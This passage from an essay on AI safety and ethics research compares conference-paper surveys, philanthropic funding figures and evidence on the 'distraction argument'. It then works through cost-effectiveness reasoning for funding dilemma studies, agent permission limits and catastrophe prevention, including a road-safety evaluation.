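*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the newest of these surveys. Silva and Serena Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and had a language model sort them by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. A second pass removed papers that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

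| Main topic | Class | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 |
| Privacy and surveillance | Ethics | 976 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 761 |
| Red teaming | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Normative and philosophical foundations | Ethics | 313 |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | Safety | 28 |

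Papers on moral dilemmas would mostly fall under philosophical foundations. Even if all 313 papers in that category were about dilemmas, which is very unlikely, they would make up 7% of the ethics papers and less than 0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted. However, the survey leaves out journals, where much of the trolley literature appears, including the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature*.

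In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they picked out 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as being on safety and reliability and put each into one of eight categories. A paper on dilemmas would probably go under "Ethics and Bias", a category mainly about harm to disadvantaged groups. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

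Strauss and colleagues also searched for risks that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical errors. These came up in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The 4% is low partly because it is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, only about 16% of which concerned safety at all. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, which are the kind of safeguards outside the model that system safety engineers want. Companies may do more of this work than they publish. The survey also misses most research on driverless cars, because it covered only papers that used terms such as "language model".

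*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that a model handles badly. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included some papers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Forced choices were not among the eight types, but the review could hardly have found many papers on them because it excluded those about a single application, such as how a driverless car should crash. Its search ended in November 2023, and it left out most preprints and all the online forums where some safety researchers publish.

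Dilemmas are much more prominent in the ethics of driverless cars. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) lists trolley problems, public acceptance and accountability as the three main ethical problems of personal driverless cars. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023), a survey of surveys, reports that several researchers think their colleagues overstress dilemmas and should pay more attention to matters like machine perception and data privacy. Dilemmas also appear in machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix objects to researchers in that field using dilemmas to check whether an algorithm decides well. So the complaint that dilemmas get too much attention is fair about public debate and these branches of ethics, but not about AI safety research as a whole.

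All these counts depend on definitions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covered many of the same conferences and found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, because it counted robustness and explainability as safety. Among the papers in both collections, Silva's method labelled as safety only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller had. The two surveys agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

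The 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk don't include all the relevant work. Silva concludes that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed work. But many people study interpretability because they hope to catch a dangerous model before it acts, and a survey that gives each paper one main topic doesn't record that motive. Some of the most relevant work, such as AISI's tests of whether models can break into networks, never goes to a conference.

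### Where the money goes

Charitable funding looks very different from the conference papers. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimates what the main donors spend on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
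| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1.75 billion |

These are rough guesses. The forecast for Longview, for example, is just double what it moved in the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. Funding has still grown enormously. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and include many of the field's early donors, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

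Much of this money comes from people who worry about catastrophes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants go mostly to reducing existential risk from AI, gave about 86% of its 2025 funding to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The OpenAI Foundation has broader aims, including cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. None of the six lists moral dilemmas as a priority.

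The bulletin covers donors, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on bodies such as AISI. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the staff and spending of every organization in the field, but the results will appear in a separate report. Even complete figures would not show what researchers are thinking about. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to lag the other by years.

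### Does one worry crowd out another?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Roytburg and Miller call the reasoning behind such complaints the distraction argument: talent, money and attention are limited, so concern about unlikely disasters takes them away from people AI already harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the editorial that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

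Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

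The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

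This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but it is weak evidence about research budgets. Participants could rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a funder who spends more on one has less for the other. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not the effect of years of lobbying, hiring and conferences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

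Silva's figures come closer to measuring research effort. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers' share of all accepted papers still grew slightly, from 4.6% to 6.0%. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds that attention to immediate problems has not fallen. Neither finding rules out that ethics would have grown faster without competition from safety. Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk and commercial pressure both pulled companies away from studying their products in use, but a change in what companies publish can't show how much each contributed.

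Whether one field takes money from another depends on what the donor would otherwise have funded. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so an extra dollar for preventing AI catastrophes might come from one of the others rather than from research on biased hiring software. A government agency with a fixed budget for AI research is much more likely to face a trade-off between the two. Someone could test this by tracking such an agency's grants over several years and asking researchers who changed topic what they would have worked on otherwise.

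### What an extra million would buy

Total spending doesn't show where the next dollar should go. A problem may be terrible but already have plenty of people working on it, or be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress. To compare projects, a funder can estimate:

benefit of extra work = expected harm × share of that harm the extra work removes

Expected harm is probability times size, and the share removed measures how tractable the problem is, given the work already done.

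Suppose a funder has $1 million for one of three projects. All the numbers here are invented:

- A study of dilemmas would improve how driverless cars behave in forced choices, which kill ten people a year. It would prevent 5% of those deaths.
- A project on safer permissions would limit what AI agents in hospitals can do by mistake. Their mistakes kill 400 people a year, and the project would prevent 5% of those deaths.
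- A project on catastrophe prevention would reduce the risk of an event that would kill ten million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, and the project would remove 0.1% of it.

| Assumptions | Dilemma study | Safer permissions | Catastrophe prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 lives a year | 20 | 1 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
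| The chance is 1 in 100, but the work removes only 0.01% of the harm | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| The permissions project removes only 0.1% of the harm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The permissions project removes 0.1%, and the dilemma study 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each project ranks first under some assumptions. With the original figures for tractability, catastrophe prevention overtakes safer permissions once the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 500. Reasonable people's estimates of that chance differ by far more than one in 500, and past losses can't settle the question when the distribution is heavy-tailed and the worst events are missing from the record. People also disagree about tractability, and someone who is sure the danger is large may still not know how to spend $1 million usefully on reducing it.

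The dilemma study could save at most ten people a year in crashes. Public acceptance is a stronger argument for funding it. If anger over a bad crash rule would delay cars that could save 2,000 people a year, and the study prevented 5% of that loss, it would save 100 people a year. The case for funding the study therefore depends much more on how the public would react than on how often forced choices happen.

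Extra spending usually removes a smaller share of the remaining harm as more people work on a problem, because they do the easiest things first. Suppose each doubling of yearly spending removes another 10% of the remaining harm. In a field that spends $1 million a year, the next million removes 10%. In a field that spends $1 billion, it removes only about 0.015%, so the remaining harm there would have to be about 660 times as large for the extra million to do as much good. On the same assumption, the growth in donations from $535 million to $1.75 billion would cut the share that the next million removes by about two thirds.

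Kapoor and colleagues claim that resilience is the most neglected defence. If they are right, that is a reason to expect a little extra money to achieve a lot there. But returns don't always diminish from the start. A very young field may first need to train people and build tools, in which case the second million could achieve more than the first.

### An estimate with real data

Rethink Priorities' *Road safety* (2023) shows how hard these estimates are even when governments have counted deaths for decades. The research group examined how much good Bloomberg Philanthropies had done by campaigning for better road-safety laws, and whether other donors should fund similar work. It concentrated on drink-driving laws in China and Vietnam and a motorcycle-helmet law in Vietnam. An evaluation commissioned by Bloomberg credited its programme with saving 159,607 lives in the two countries. Open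 Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had reduced this to 70,414 by giving Bloomberg 75% of the credit, and only for ten years.

Rethink Priorities arrived at 11,958. It thought the laws had worked less well than the evaluation assumed, and it also asked how much sooner each country got an effective law because of the campaigning. China's government was already acting against drink-driving before Bloomberg's programme began there, so the researchers credited the campaign with only 0.4 years of the law's effect. In Vietnam, campaigners had helped to design and promote the helmet law, after which helmet use among adult motorcyclists rose from 6% to 96% in a year. The researchers credited campaigning there with 3.8 years.

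The return on the money then depended on which costs they included:

| Method | Value of the health gained for each dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Count only the $5.95 million spent on campaigning in the two countries | $6,431 |
| Count the same spending, but assume that about three in four campaigns fail | $1,544 |
| Count all $259 million that Bloomberg spent on road safety from 2007 to 2020 | $148 |

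Rethink Priorities prefers the middle figure, which is about $65 for each year of healthy life saved. The highest figure covers only two countries, chosen because the laws seemed to have saved so many lives there, while the lowest leaves out what the programme achieved elsewhere. The researchers also guessed the failure rate. In a sample of 84 campaigns, 52% had failed, but they assumed a higher rate because they suspected that the sample contained too many successes.

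The highest return is 43 times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from the choice of costs, so better death counts would not remove it. The death counts were also poor, since three Chinese data sources showed an improvement after the 2011 drink-driving law and three did not. Someone estimating the value of preventing an AI catastrophe has no deaths to count and no sample of past campaigns, so an estimate that looks much more precise than this one deserves suspicion.

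The exercise was still useful because it exposed an assumption about credit that had made the benefits look far too large and pointed to specific gaps, such as urban speed limits of 80 to 90 km/h in Pakistan and Thailand. A funder could do the same for AI by asking how much sooner a grant would bring a safeguard into use. If a company would have separated its live and test databases next year anyway, the funder should credit the grant with only one year of the benefit.

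### What the formula leaves out

Some projects reduce more than one kind of harm. Limits on an agent's permissions prevent ordinary errors and might also slow a dangerous model or an attacker. Suppose the permissions project in the invented example also removed 0.05% of the catastrophic harm. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100, that would save another 50 lives a year and bring the project's total to 70. The project would save fewer of those extra lives if the model were capable enough to get around the limits.

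*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how present systems might worsen other existential risks, so work on today's AI may also help prevent catastrophes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that safety and ethics researchers share concerns about transparency and weak governance. But 95% of the 3,555 papers they collected did not seriously engage with the other field, so some projects that would serve both are probably going unnoticed.

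The formula also assumes that anyone can do any kind of work. A philosopher who gives up trolley cases can't immediately become a security engineer, and might do more good by working on fairness at crosswalks than by writing mediocre software. Money is easier to move than people, but funders still have to find someone able to do the work. The divide between safety and ethics may be easier to cross than their separate conferences suggest. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, but about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

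Adding up expected deaths also hides who bears the harm. Silva and Oduro object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while most have none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A funder who leaves a harm off the list values it at zero. A funder who includes discrimination would still have to judge how to compare an unfair refusal of medical care with a small chance of mass death, because the formula doesn't provide that comparison.

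Finally, a project that saves nobody directly may help people spend later money better. Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100. Using the original figures for tractability and ignoring diminishing returns, each million spent on catastrophe prevention saves an average of 50.5 lives a year, so the whole budget would save 505. If a $1 million study could reveal the true chance, the funder could put the other $9 million into either permissions or catastrophe prevention, whichever would save more lives, and would save an average of 540 a year. No study could determine the chance so precisely, and with a budget below about $6.3 million, even paying for this perfect study would save fewer lives than spending everything on catastrophe prevention.
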